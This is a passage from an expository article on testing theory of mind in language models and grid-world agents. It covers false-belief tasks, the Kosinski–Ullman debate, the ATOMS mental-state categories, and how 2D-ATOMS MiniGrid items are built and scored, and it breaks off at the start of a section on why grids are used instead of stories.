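# Testing theory of mind in language agents with mental-state categories and grid-world tasks

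## Background: theory of mind, language agents and grid worlds

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, wants and intentions, to oneself and others, and to use them to predict or explain behaviour. People do this all the time without noticing. For example, a passer-by who sees a man patting his pockets at a front door concludes that he wants to get in and thinks he has his keys. Psychologists have tested this ability in children since the 1980s. More recently, researchers have given similar tests to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to continue a passage by training on very large amounts of text. Most of these tests are short stories followed by a question. Fewer use a grid world, a simulated board of cells on which figures move around, open doors and pick things up. The model must infer from the figures' movements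 what they want, know or believe.

### Why the ability is hard to test

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" in a paper on chimpanzees. They wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it "imputes mental states to himself and others". They called it a theory because mental states can't be observed directly and must be inferred, and because the inferences yield predictions of what others will do. Their list of mental states begins with purpose or intention, followed by knowledge, belief, doubt, guessing, pretending and liking. They also noted that one mental state can be about another, as when Mary knows that John thinks he will win. A later classification, which covers tests for young children, has seven categories.

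Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched thirty-second videotapes of a human actor in a cage trying to reach bananas that were inaccessible in one of four ways. The trainer froze the last five seconds on the screen, gave Sarah two photographs, and left the room. One photograph showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box when the bananas hung from the ceiling. Sarah chose that photograph in 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came on one problem, where the actor first had to unload heavy cement blocks from a box.

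Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah believed that the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. She was not just matching objects between film and photograph, because every object appeared in every scene. But a chimpanzee that has often reached for things may recognise a familiar sequence and choose the picture that completes it, or choose what it would do in the actor's place. They conceded that this first experiment could not decide between these explanations.

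*Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* (Ma, Sansom and colleagues, 2023) points out that people have privileged access to their own mental states. Everyone else has only their behaviour and expression to go on, so no test of theory of mind can check an attributed belief against the belief itself. A tester can instead ask for a prediction of the person's behaviour. Most of the work in designing such a test is finding a situation where someone who keeps track of the person's mind will predict one thing and someone who doesn't will predict another.

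### The Sally-Anne task

The best-known test is a puppet play that the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) adapted it for a study of autistic children in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* The child watches a doll named Sally put a marble in a basket and leave. While Sally is gone, the child sees another doll, Anne, move the marble to a box. Sally then returns, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

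The correct answer is "in the basket". The child knows that the marble is in the box, so to answer correctly the child has to set that knowledge aside and go by what Sally last saw. A child who just reports where things are will say "in the box". If Sally had stayed and watched, both kinds of child would have said "box", and the experimenter could not have told them apart. This is why psychologists use false beliefs, beliefs that do not match the world, as their standard test.

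Children solve the task by about the age of four, according to Leslie (1994), one of the designers of the 1985 study. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies because the findings seemed to conflict. In the early experiments, older preschoolers passed consistently and younger children systematically erred, but some later ones found understanding in three-year-olds, or conditions that helped them. The systematic errors suggest that the younger children weren't guessing, since a child guessing between two containers would be right about half the time.

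A second task, often given alongside this one, uses a container with a misleading label. The experimenter shows the child a crayon box that turns out to hold sweets and asks what someone who has never looked inside will think it contains. Psychologists call this the unexpected-contents task, and they call tasks like Sally-Anne unexpected-transfer tasks.

### False-belief stories for language models

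Both tasks fit into a paragraph of text, which makes them easy to give to a language model. Ma and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Maarten Sap and others that found a clear lack of theory of mind in GPT-3, a model released by OpenAI in 2020. But early in 2023, Kosinski's *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* reported that the first version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of 40 false-belief tasks and the January 2022 version solved 70%, comparable with six-year-olds.

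Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to two of Kosinski's stories. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too, and John returns. GPT-3.5 had answered both original stories correctly with near certainty. Ullman's changes remove the false belief, or at least the reason for it.

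| Change to the story | What the character should think | What GPT-3.5 predicted, with its probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate, 95% |
| Sam cannot read | The label gives no clue | Chocolate, 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has said the bag holds popcorn | Popcorn | Chocolate, 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | Popcorn | Chocolate, 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | The cat is in the box | In the other container, 94% |
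| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | The cat is in the box | In the basket, 99% |

The last row is the most damaging. Mark put the cat in the box himself, so his belief should be easy to predict, and the answer "basket" looks like a pattern learned from the many stories in which somebody searches in the wrong place. The failures were not uniform. When the prompt about the transparent bag read "She loves eating" instead of "She believes that the bag is full of", the model slightly favoured popcorn (58%).

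Ullman argues that a few failures should count heavily against many passes. Suppose a machine gets a hundred easy multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average score is above 99%, but the sensible conclusion is that it has memorised answers rather than learned to multiply.

Kosinski responded by making the test much stricter. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), in its revised version, added three true-belief controls to each false-belief story. These are near-copies in which the character learns the truth, for example by looking inside the bag or hearing about the move by telephone. Each of the four stories also had a reversed version, with the two contents or locations swapped. Each of the resulting eight stories came with two questions, one about the facts and one about the character's belief, and a model had to answer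 all sixteen correctly to earn credit for the task. The best GPT-3 model dropped from 90% to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories, and to 20% with the controls added. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 dropped from 95% to 75%, still level with six-year-olds.

Kosinski also objected that Ullman had used only two of the forty tasks, and that a model that fails on transparent bags may lack the concept of transparency rather than the concept of belief. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) gives some support to the second objection. It found that models often fail to infer that seeing a clear container means knowing what is in it. That objection does not explain the Mark question, which involves no transparent objects.

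Kosinski and Ullman disagree less about the facts than their titles suggest. Kosinski's own controls support Ullman's findings about the GPT-3 generation, and Ullman's experiments did not include GPT-4. They disagree mainly about what passing a test shows. Kosinski argues that either the models that pass have something like theory of mind or the tests never measured it in people. Ullman rejects that choice, arguing that a test can be sound for humans, given what we assume about how they reach their answers, and still show little about a machine that may reach its answers differently.

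As models have improved, the scores themselves have become less interesting. The transparent bag continued to mislead some models for a while. In *A T-o-M test*, an informal forum comparison using a single prompt, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus answered "popcorn" while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 answered "chocolate". Current models pass the classic short versions, and in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) ask what computation inside the model produces that success.

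### What makes a language model an agent

In all of these tests, the model completes a text, and nothing it writes affects the characters. Ma and colleagues call this the role of a passive observer. They contrast it with the role of an active agent, which perceives its physical and social surroundings, reasons about others' mental states, communicates with them, and acts on the environment to complete a task. Only three of the benchmarks they reviewed put the model in the active role.

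An ordinary language model becomes a language agent when it is run in a loop. A program describes the current situation in text, the model replies with an action, and the program carries out the action and describes what has changed. This repeats until the task is finished or time runs out. Researchers also use "language agent" more loosely, for a model that only watches other figures act and answers questions about them.

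### MiniGrid, a typical grid world

A common choice of environment for theory-of-mind tests is MiniGrid, free software that began at the Mila institute in Quebec as a tool for graduate students. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a rectangular board of tiles, each either empty or occupied by one object. The objects include walls, doors, keys, balls, boxes and a goal square, and they come in red, green, blue, purple, yellow and grey. By default, the same action in the same position always has the same result.

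A figure on the board faces north, south, east or west and has seven actions:

- turn left
- turn right
- move forward
- pick up an object
- drop an object
- toggle, which opens a door directly in front
- done

The figure can stand only on an empty tile or in an open doorway. It cannot move sideways or backwards, so reaching the tile on its left takes two steps, one to turn and one to move. An observer can therefore often tell from a turn where the figure is going before it moves.

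The Farama Foundation, which hosts the software, documents a standard board with a key, a locked door and a green goal square behind the door. A run might begin with these eleven actions: move forward, pick up, move forward twice, turn right, move forward twice, turn left, toggle, move forward twice. The figure has now taken the key, walked to the far wall, followed the wall to the door, unlocked it and gone through. The ordered record of the figure's actions, positions and facing directions is called a trajectory, and it contains no words like "wants" or "thinks".

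Many figures in MiniGrid learn their behaviour by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a numerical reward. The formula appears in *BabyAI* (2018), a paper on a platform for teaching agents to follow instructions that runs on MiniGrid:

reward = 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed)

An agent that fails gets a reward of zero. With 100 steps allowed, success in 20 steps earns 0.82 and success in 80 earns 0.28. Training on this reward favours short routes, so an observer inferring an agent's goal from its path needs to explain any detour.

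MiniGrid can show a figure the whole board, but by default the figure sees only a seven-by-seven square of tiles in the direction it is facing, including its own tile. It cannot see through walls or closed doors, so what it doesn't know follows from the layout. The author of a story has to write that Sally left the room, whereas a reader of a grid-world trajectory has to notice that a figure behind a shut door misses whatever happens on the other side.

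### The tested model and the observed agent

The literature uses "agent" both for the language model that takes the test and for the figures on the board, which can be confusing. Here, "tested model" means the language model whose theory of mind the researchers are measuring, and "observed agent" means the simulated figure whose mental state that model must infer. In the puppet play, the child is in the tested model's position and Sally is the observed agent.

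The tested model and the observed agent usually have different information. A passive tested model typically receives a written account of everything that happened on the board, while the observed agent had only its own limited view. If the tested model answers from the full account, it makes the same mistake as the child who says "in the box".

These tests work even if the observed agent has no mind. Sally, in the Sally-Anne test, was a doll, and Ma and colleagues took their material partly from planning programs and reinforcement-learning algorithms and partly from people. When the correct answer is "the figure believes the ball is in the left room", it is based on what the figure could have seen and what a person in its place would conclude. In the active tests, the tested model also moves its own figure, often with a limited view, and has to infer what the others want or know in time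 to act on it.

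## How mental states are sorted into categories

Ma and colleagues took their list of mental states from Abilities in Theory of Mind Space (ATOMS), a classification that psychologists published in 2020 after reviewing tests for young children. Its seven categories are emotions, desires, intentions, percepts, knowledge, beliefs and non-literal communication. They chose it partly because tests for children under six have simple, comparable set-ups, without the complicated physical and social interaction that would be hard to reproduce for a language model.

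### How the ATOMS team arrived at seven categories

The ATOMS team started from existing studies and tests rather than from a theory of how the mind works. They searched psychology and medical databases for studies from 1983, when Wimmer and Perner published the first false-belief task, to October 2019, and went through the catalogues of nine test publishers. To qualify, a study had to report original data, include children under six and use a test that produced a score or a classification. The team found 830 such studies. Many used variations of the same test, so the team grouped similar tests together, which left 220 distinct measures.

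The team then noted which mental state or social situation the child had to understand for each measure. It derived the seven categories from these notes and divided them into 39 sub-abilities. Another 25 measures sample several categories at once, and the team grouped these separately as "comprehensive measures".

| Category | What it covers | Example of a task for children | Measures | Studies |
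|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | What someone takes to be true, whether or not it is | Say where Sally will look for her marble | 49 | 627 (75.5%) |
| Emotions | Feelings and emotional reactions | Say how a character who hides a feeling really feels | 37 | 198 (23.9%) |
| Desires | Wanting or preferring something, without commitment to act on it | Give an adult the food that the adult likes | 26 | 178 (21.4%) |
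| Knowledge | Having or lacking a true piece of information | Say whether someone who has not looked inside a closed box knows what is in it | 25 | 163 (19.6%) |
| Percepts | What someone can see or otherwise sense from where they are | Say which picture a person sitting opposite can see | 26 | 97 (11.7%) |
| Intentions | Commitment to a goal or to a course of action | Complete an action that an adult tried and failed to do | 16 | 36 (4.3%) |
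| Non-literal communication | Speech whose point differs from its literal content | Explain why a character said something untrue | 16 | 30 (3.6%) |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can use several tests. They reflect what psychologists have chosen to test, not what matters most in understanding people. The unexpected-contents task appears in 414 of the 830 studies and the unexpected-transfer task in 396. Only one study measured the tendency to see intentions in ambiguous visual figures, which is close to what a model must do in a grid-world test. AI researchers have made different choices, and Ma and colleagues found in their review of existing benchmarks that most of the work concerned beliefs and intentions.

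A category can contain quite different abilities. The ATOMS team divided desires into four:

- understanding that different people may want different things (10 measures, 130 studies)
- understanding that one person may have several desires, at once or in succession (5 measures, 5 studies)
- understanding that desires influence what people do and feel (10 measures, 49 studies)
- explaining why someone acts against a desire they have stated (1 measure, 1 study)

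The best-known desire test, the yummy-yucky task, belongs to the first group. An adult acts delighted by one food and disgusted by another, then asks for some. The child must hand over the food the adult liked, even if the child prefers the other one. Children can do this at around 18 months. Explaining a contradiction is much more open-ended. If a boy says he wants to play outside and then stays in, he may want something else more, or he may think it is raining. A good explanation may therefore involve a belief, even though the test counts as a desire test. A high score for "desire" is hard to interpret without knowing which of the four abilities the questions tested.

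### Belief, desire and intention as causes of action

Philosophers and designers of software agents have also sorted mental states by what an agent needs in order to act, usually into beliefs, desires and intentions. The philosopher Michael Bratman did much to establish intention as a separate category. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) starts from the observation that people are "planning creatures". They settle in advance what they will do, sometimes choosing between options that seem equally attractive, and these plans coordinate their later actions with one another and with other people's actions. Bratman treats intentions as separate states because ordinary desires and beliefs do not do this.

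Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, make an engineering case for distinguishing beliefs from desires, using an air-traffic system under test at Sydney airport. The system receives wind readings only from some aircraft at some times, so it has to store information about conditions that no single reading provides, and this stored information is called its beliefs. It also needs a record of its objectives, called its desires, such as landing one flight at 19:00 and another at 19:01, which may not all be achievable together.

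In principle, the system could work out the best action from its beliefs and desires at every moment, but the wind may change while it is calculating. Constant reconsideration wastes time and may make it act too late, while a system that never reconsiders may carry out a plan that no longer makes sense. Rao and Georgeff's solution is to store the chosen course of action as the system's intention and reopen the choice only when something important changes.

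In this scheme the categories are parts of a causal account. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) describes how cognitive scientists usually formalise this account. They draw a network with arrows from a belief node and a desire node to an action node. The network can predict an action from a belief and a desire, or infer probable beliefs and desires from an action. One model from 2006 begins with four nodes and an agent that acts on the true state of the world. After observing the agent's behaviour, the model adds a fifth node for a belief that depends on what the agent perceives. The four-node version would predict that Sally looks in the box, where the object is, while the five-node version would predict that she looks in the basket, where she left it.

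ATOMS lists Sally's desire for her marble and her belief about its location under separate headings, and it does not explain how the two together lead her to the basket. A test designer who wants to derive the right answer from the events on a board therefore needs something like the belief-desire-intention scheme. ATOMS is better for checking coverage, because a designer who worked only from beliefs, desires and intentions could easily forget to test emotions or irony. Rao and Georgeff argue that an agent in the setting they consider needs all three states, but they do not argue that three are enough.

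The comparison also shows that the seven ATOMS categories are not all the same kind. The ATOMS team describe them as "mental states and social situations", and non-literal communication is not a mental state. For example, someone who tells a white lie about an ugly present believes it is ugly, intends the giver to think otherwise, and wants to spare the giver's feelings. Understanding the lie requires working out this belief, intention and desire.

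### Two formal definitions from 2026

Chandra and colleagues object that each such network describes one situation, with a fixed number of agents, whereas people apply the same understanding to any number of situations. They propose that a theory of mind is more like a programming language. Their example, memo, has basic terms that include "knows", "wants", "thinks", "chooses" and "observes". A programmer combines these terms to describe a particular case and can nest them to any depth, as in "Zoe thinks Ali thinks".

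In one of their examples, Ali picks a bar to visit after work. He likes good bars and dislikes walking, so the program makes him choose each bar b with a probability proportional to

exp(quality(b) − distance(b))

Zoe wants to meet Ali but does not know where he will go, so her choice has to depend on where she expects him to be. If the programmer makes it depend on where he actually is, memo produces an error, because Zoe would have to be clairvoyant. In a more general language, the faulty program runs and gives a nearly 100% chance that they meet. The programmer has made the same mistake as someone who says that Sally will look in the box. The rule against this mistake is built into memo, and Chandra and colleagues regard such rules as the content of the theory.

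Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, defines theory of mind by what goes in and what comes out. A machine with a theory of mind learns a function f that takes an agent a in an environment e and returns a model m of that agent. The model then takes the environment and returns a set of "insights" o:

f(a, e) = m, and m(e) = o

In Cuzzolin's definition, the insights might be the agent's intention, its most likely next decision or its emotional state. Cuzzolin deliberately leaves the list open and gives no insight priority over the others. Because the definition is so broad, it covers every task in ATOMS, but a test designer cannot use it to identify what a suite is missing and has to get the list of insights from elsewhere.

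### Desire and intention

Ma and colleagues define intentions as choices with commitment, usually tied to concrete actions, and desires as motivational states that need not involve commitment. Bratman distinguishes the two by noting that a person who knows there is no time today to both play basketball and finish a paper can sensibly want to do both, but cannot rationally intend to do both. Similarly, a grid-world figure that can carry only one key can want two, but it should not plan to carry both at once.

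Inferring an intention from an action is difficult because, as Bratman argues, someone who does a thing intentionally must intend something, but not necessarily that thing. He imagines a person playing two video games at once, one with each hand. Each game has a target that is difficult to hit, and the player knows that the games are linked so that nobody can hit both. Trying for both is still sensible because it improves the chance of hitting one. Suppose the player hits target 1 through skill, and so seems to have hit it intentionally. If that required an intention to hit target 1, the player must also have intended to hit target 2, since the two attempts were exactly alike. Intending both would be irrational because both cannot happen, yet the player did nothing irrational. Similarly, an observed agent that walks purposefully towards a door may only be keeping two options open.

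If nothing changes while an agent walks straight to a goal, its behavior fits a desire and an intention equally well, but a change in circumstances can reveal its commitment. Rao and Georgeff describe three kinds of agent. A blindly committed agent refuses any change in its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its plan. A single-minded agent drops the plan when a change in its beliefs warrants it, and an open-minded agent also drops it when its desires change. An observer could tell these agents apart by watching what they do after a door closes or a more attractive object appears.

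Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, argues that an intention is simply a desire paired with a belief. If that is right, a suite that reports separate scores for desire and intention partly measures the same thing twice. The tasks would still make different demands, though. To complete an adult's failed action, a child has to work out the intended result, which never occurred, whereas in the yummy-yucky task the adult's face shows the preference.

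### Knowledge and belief

It is natural to think of knowledge as belief with something added, such as truth and good reasons. On that view, anyone who attributes knowledge must first attribute a belief. Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues, in *Knowledge before Belief*, argue that the order is the other way round. They begin with four features of knowledge:

- People can know only what is true, although they can believe anything.
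- A true belief is not always knowledge. John thinks he has a house key in his pocket. That key has fallen out, but a spare he has forgotten about is in another pocket of the same jacket. He is right by luck, and it would be odd to say that he knows.
- Other people can know things that the observer doesn't. One can say that Suzy knows where to buy an Italian newspaper without knowing where oneself.
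- Knowledge is not tied to one sense. People can get it by seeing, hearing or reasoning.

Children usually succeed on knowledge tasks at three, before they can pass false-belief tasks. Apes show a similar split. Phillips and colleagues describe an experiment in which chimpanzees competed for hidden food. Sometimes the competitor saw where the food ended up. Other times it missed the food being moved, so it had a false belief, or missed the food being taken out and put back in the same place, so its belief happened to be true. The chimpanzees were more cautious about going for the best food when the competitor had seen everything, but treated the other two cases alike. They seem to have tracked whether the competitor had seen what happened rather than where it thought the food was.

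Rakoczy and Proft (2022), in *Knowledge before belief ascription?*, accept most of this evidence but think it concerns a simpler notion than adult knowledge. Suppose Eve sees Clark Kent enter a house. Whether she knows that Superman is in the house depends on whether she knows that they are the same person. A child who only tracks what Eve has seen cannot tell whether she knows this. Children begin to understand such cases at around four, the same age at which they pass false-belief tasks, and results on the two kinds of task correlate strongly. Rakoczy and Proft therefore conclude that a basic form of knowledge attribution comes before belief attribution, and that the full form develops together with it. Sobel (2021), in *There's more to consider than knowledge and belief*, adds that belief appears to come before knowledge in many cases that Phillips and colleagues do not directly address.

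Rakoczy and Proft's amendment is convincing, and it matters for grid-world tests, which mostly use the basic notion of knowledge. In these tests, "Does the figure know where the ball is?" usually means "Was the figure in a position to find out?", which a model can answer by checking lines of sight. To answer "Where does the figure think the ball is?", the model must report the figure's outdated belief about the board. Even for the same trajectory, which of these questions is harder may differ between language models and children.

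### Tasks that involve several mental states

The ATOMS team placed each measure in the category that seemed to fit best, and they acknowledge that many measures could go in more than one. Their example is a story about Ella the elephant. Someone secretly replaces the contents of a can of her favourite drink with a drink she dislikes, and the child has to say how Ella feels when she sees the can. To give the right answer, "happy", the child needs to know what Ella likes, what she thinks is in the can, and how people feel when they expect to get what they like. The team put the task under beliefs, but a child might fail it only because they forgot which drink Ella prefers.

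Even in tasks that look simple, a question about desire may depend on a correct judgement about perception. Six-month-old infants who watch someone reach for object A rather than object B usually expect that person to reach for A again. If B was hidden from the person during the first reach, the infants make no such prediction, according to a study that Phillips and colleagues describe. The reach shows a preference only if the person could see both objects. In the same way, when a figure on a board walks to a red ball, this does not show that it prefers red if a wall hid the blue ball from it.

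Designers can reduce the ambiguity by asking about each step separately, for example with a control question about what Ella likes, but many don't. Ma and colleagues complain that most benchmarks for language models combine several mental states without making clear which ones they target, which makes progress hard to measure.

### Whether the tests require thinking about minds

A task can be in one of these categories without measuring theory of mind. In *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, Quesque and Rossetti (2020) examined the classic tests and concluded that most do not require participants to represent another person's mental state, and that some do not require them to represent any mental state. They argue that many of these tests measure simpler processes.

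*The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety* summarises two requirements for theory-of-mind tasks. A task must involve attributing a mental state to someone else, and the participant must keep that state distinct from their own. The second requirement rules out tasks that participants can answer correctly by reporting what they themselves see or think. *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* applies the requirements to well-known tests. False-belief tasks meet both, and so do the Strange Stories, a set of short stories about lies, jokes and sarcasm. Reading the Mind in the Eyes, in which participants name a mental state from a picture of a person's eyes, does not meet both. A participant can learn that a certain look goes with the word "worried" without considering what the person is worried about.

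Defenders of the existing research can reply that even if most types of test are faulty, the most common ones are not, and much of the research on young children uses these. Each of the two standard false-belief tasks appears in nearly half of the studies in the ATOMS review.

They can also reply that a task does not need a false belief to distinguish two minds. In *Factive Theory of Mind*, Phillips and Norby argue that insisting on false beliefs confuses one kind of mental content with the general ability to represent how someone else understands the world. In an experiment with chimpanzees and bonobos, the ape could see that a human competitor was watching where the food went, but could not see where it went. The experimenters then swapped the containers in full view of both. The apes preferred the container that the competitor reached for, as if they thought the competitor knew something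 they did not. Participants cannot solve such a task using only their own information about the food's location, so a knowledge task of this kind can meet the second requirement.

These replies are less convincing for the emotion category. Of its 37 measures, 19 ask children to connect a typical situation with a typical feeling. A child can learn that people are happy at birthday parties and sad at funerals without thinking about any particular person's mind. The ATOMS team included these measures even though the definition of theory of mind it adopted assigns such inferences to a separate system. The six measures in which a person's reaction is unusual for the situation provide better evidence, because the general rule gives the wrong answer.

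A task that appears to meet both requirements may still not be enough to test theory of mind in a language model. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) cites Quesque and Rossetti and warns that a model may pass or fail a test for reasons the test's designers did not intend. Ullman had the same concern about false-belief stories.

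## How a grid-world test is built and scored

How designers build and score each item determines whether a model can pass a test for reasons they did not intend. Most of these choices are visible in 2D-ATOMS, a set of grid-world tasks that Ma and colleagues published in 2023. The set has ten tasks with 100 items each. Nine tasks cover the seven ATOMS categories, with two each for intention and belief, and the tenth checks whether the model can follow events on the grid. Ma and colleagues call the set a proof of concept, "far from being exhaustive or systematic".

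### One item from start to finish

Each item begins in the MiniGrid simulator. A program usually generates the board from a seed, a number that can be reused to reproduce the same board or changed to get a new one. Most MiniGrid environments are generated this way, with a different room in every run, according to *Rank the Episodes* (2021).

The method for moving the observed agent varies by task. In the intention tasks, a planner computes the shortest route to a goal. In the belief and knowledge tasks, the agent follows rules that the researchers wrote. In the desire task, its behaviour comes from reinforcement learning. For percepts, the researchers collected all 100 trajectories by hand.

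Another program turns the run into a text prompt that gives the size of the board, the objects and their coordinates, and the agent's position, direction and possible actions. It usually also describes what the agent can see and what it is trying to do. The prompt then shows the board in letters, followed by a numbered list of the agent's actions. The researchers leave out anything that would give the answer away, so the percept prompts do not mention how far the agent can see.

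Ma and colleagues print one complete prompt, from the short-term intention task. Its board looks like this, with the agent's route added:

| Row | Column 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ |
| 1 | ■ | | | | | ■ |
| 2 | ■ | | start | step 3 | steps 4 and 5 | ■ |
| 3 | ■ | | key | | | ■ |
| 4 | ■ | | | | box | ■ |
| 5 | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ |

Coordinates give the column first. The agent starts at (2, 2) facing left, with a key just below it at (2, 3) and a box at (4, 4). The prompt tells the tested model that the agent is heading for one of the two objects, but not which one. The agent then takes five actions. It turns left twice to face right, moves forward two cells to (4, 2), and turns right to face down. The model must choose the next action from "left", "right" and "forward".

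The first turn fits either goal, because it leaves the agent facing the key in the next cell but is also the first of the two turns needed to face right. The second turn rules out the key, because an agent that wanted the key had already reached it. The goal must be the box, which is now two cells ahead, so the answer is "forward". That move puts the agent next to the box and completes the shortest route.

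The answer key comes from the planner, which has already computed the whole route. Ma and colleagues show the model only the first part of that route, cutting it off at a random step, usually near the point where the best routes to the two objects separate. They never cut exactly at that point, because the next action would then depend on a goal the agent had not yet revealed. In the sample item, the routes separate after the first action, and the model sees four more actions. When the cut comes before the separation, both routes continue with the same action, so a model can answer correctly without knowing the goal.

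The model replies with a single letter, and its score is the percentage of the 100 items on which that letter matches the key. Ma and colleagues used this method because the two models they tested, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, did not supply probabilities for the possible answers. Models with public weights do, which allows another method. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, scored each option by

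(1/n) × Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

where n is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the option. The option with the highest average counts as the model's answer. This method never yields an unusable reply, but it gives the model no chance to reason in writing first.

A score depends on the prompt as well as the model. Ma and colleagues presented the items in three ways: alone (zero-shot), after one solved example (one-shot), and with a request to reason step by step before answering (chain of thought). Some combinations have no score because the prompt was too long for the model. Neither the example nor the reasoning helped consistently. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) describes a similar pattern across the field. Chain of thought tends to help when the prompt includes a solved example. Without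 one, it often does not help, and in a comparison of ten models it lowered average performance in English by 2.1%.

### Where the right answers come from

The ten tasks differ in what makes an answer correct.

| Task | What the tested model must say | What fixes the answer | Random guessing earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality check | Which of two objects the agent is closer to at the end | Positions on the board | 50% |
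| Short-term intention | The agent's next action | The planner's route | 33% |
| Long-term intention | Which of three subgoals the agent is pursuing | The planner's current subgoal | 33% |
| Desire | Which of two kinds of object the agent prefers, if either | The rewards used in training | 33% |
| Percepts | Whether the agent sees three cells ahead or any distance | The view range set for the agent | 50% |
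| First-order belief | Which of two boards matches the agent's belief | What the agent could see, plus a rule about belief | 50% |
| Second-order belief | Which of two boards matches one agent's belief about the other's belief | What each agent could see, plus a rule about belief | 50% |
| Non-literal communication | Whether the agent truthfully claims to have visited an object | The record of its visits | 50% |
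| Knowledge | Whether the agent knew where an object was | What the agent knew at the start | 50% |
| Emotion | How an onlooker feels about another agent | The designers' judgement | 50% |

In the desire task, an agent with a preference earns ten times as much reward for one kind of object as for the other, while an agent without a preference earns the same for both. In the percept task, the agent sees either a three-by-three square in front of it or a 101-by-101 square, which is larger than any board in the set. The answer key records these simulation settings.

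In the emotion task, one agent pushes another into a small lake, and a third either sees this or does not. Nothing in the simulator corresponds to the third agent's emotion, so the answer key relies on the designers' judgment that a witness would be angry. In the belief tasks, the answer comes partly from the simulator, which records who was behind a shut door when the ball moved, and partly from the designers' rule that an agent goes on believing what it last saw.

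The simulator sets the correct answers, so the answer key is certain, but a trajectory may not contain enough evidence to infer them. For example, an agent that prefers blue balls may take the same route as an agent with no preference if the three nearest balls happen to be blue. Similarly, a short-sighted agent may walk straight to its goal by luck. Even a perfect reasoner would get some of these items wrong, so the highest achievable score could be well below 100%.

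Testing people on the same items would give an idea of that limit and show whether people agree with the designers about the emotions. Of the 49 papers in Sarıtaş and colleagues' review that tested language models, only 17 included a comparison with people. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, using GridToM, a later set of grid-world belief tests that they built. They gave each of twelve people 100 items. On the text version, people answered about 98% of the first-order belief questions correctly, so nearly all of those items can be solved from the information given.

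### What guessing earns

A model that picks letters at random gets about half of the two-option items right and a third of the three-option items. A model that gives the same answer every time can do better if that answer is common in the answer key. In the desire task, half of the items come from agents with no preference, so always answering "no preference" scores about 50%. A score near 50% on this task is therefore no evidence that a model can recognise desires. In the short-term intention task, always answering "forward" probably scores more than a third, since a shortest route across a large room consists mostly of forward moves.

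A standard correction makes scores on different tasks easier to compare. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the items and guesses on the rest with success rate g. Its expected score is s = k + (1 − k)g, which rearranges to

k = (s − g) ÷ (1 − g)

A score of 75% means k = 50% on a two-option task and about 63% on a three-option one. Each task has only 100 items, so a model that guesses on a two-option task will score between 40% and 60% about nineteen times in twenty. Small differences between models or prompts therefore mean little.

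A better defence against constant answers is to pair the items and give credit only when a model gets both right. Sarıtaş and colleagues call this joint accuracy, and Kosinski's stricter story test worked in a similar way. In GridToM, each false-belief story has a true-belief partner in which the agent sees the change because its door stays open. Li and colleagues found that Llama 3.3, given the text version, answered every first-order false-belief item correctly and every true-belief item incorrectly, so it averaged 50% but solved no pairs. GPT-4o also had a perfect false-belief score but solved only 14.2% of the pairs, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

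2D-ATOMS scores each item separately. Its belief tasks vary what the agents see, but a model gets credit for passing one version even if it fails the other.

### The reality check

When a model wrongly predicts where an agent thinks a ball is, it may have failed to separate the agent's belief from the facts, or it may have misread the board and lost track of the ball. The reality check is meant to help distinguish these explanations. The board contains two to twelve objects, and the agent either visits an object or takes ten random actions. The model must then say which of two objects the agent is closer to.

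GPT-4 scored 83% zero-shot and 95% one-shot, and GPT-3.5 reached 78% with chain of thought. Corrected for guessing, these scores become 66%, 90% and 56%. Chance could easily explain the gap between 78% and 83%, but not the one between 78% and 95%. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models had limited awareness of the situation in a very simple world, which was enough to make the other tasks worth giving.

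A model can pass the check using only the last line of the action list and the list of objects, because each line states where the agent is after that action. In the sample item, the agent ends at (4, 2), two steps from the box and three from the key, so the answer would be "box" whatever happened earlier. Passing therefore doesn't show that a model can work out what a wall or a closed door hides, which the belief tasks depend on. A closer control for a belief item would use the same trajectory and ask where the ball is now and whether the door was shut when the ball moved.

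### Why use a grid rather than a story

Ma and colleagues give three arguments for using simulated environments instead of stories.

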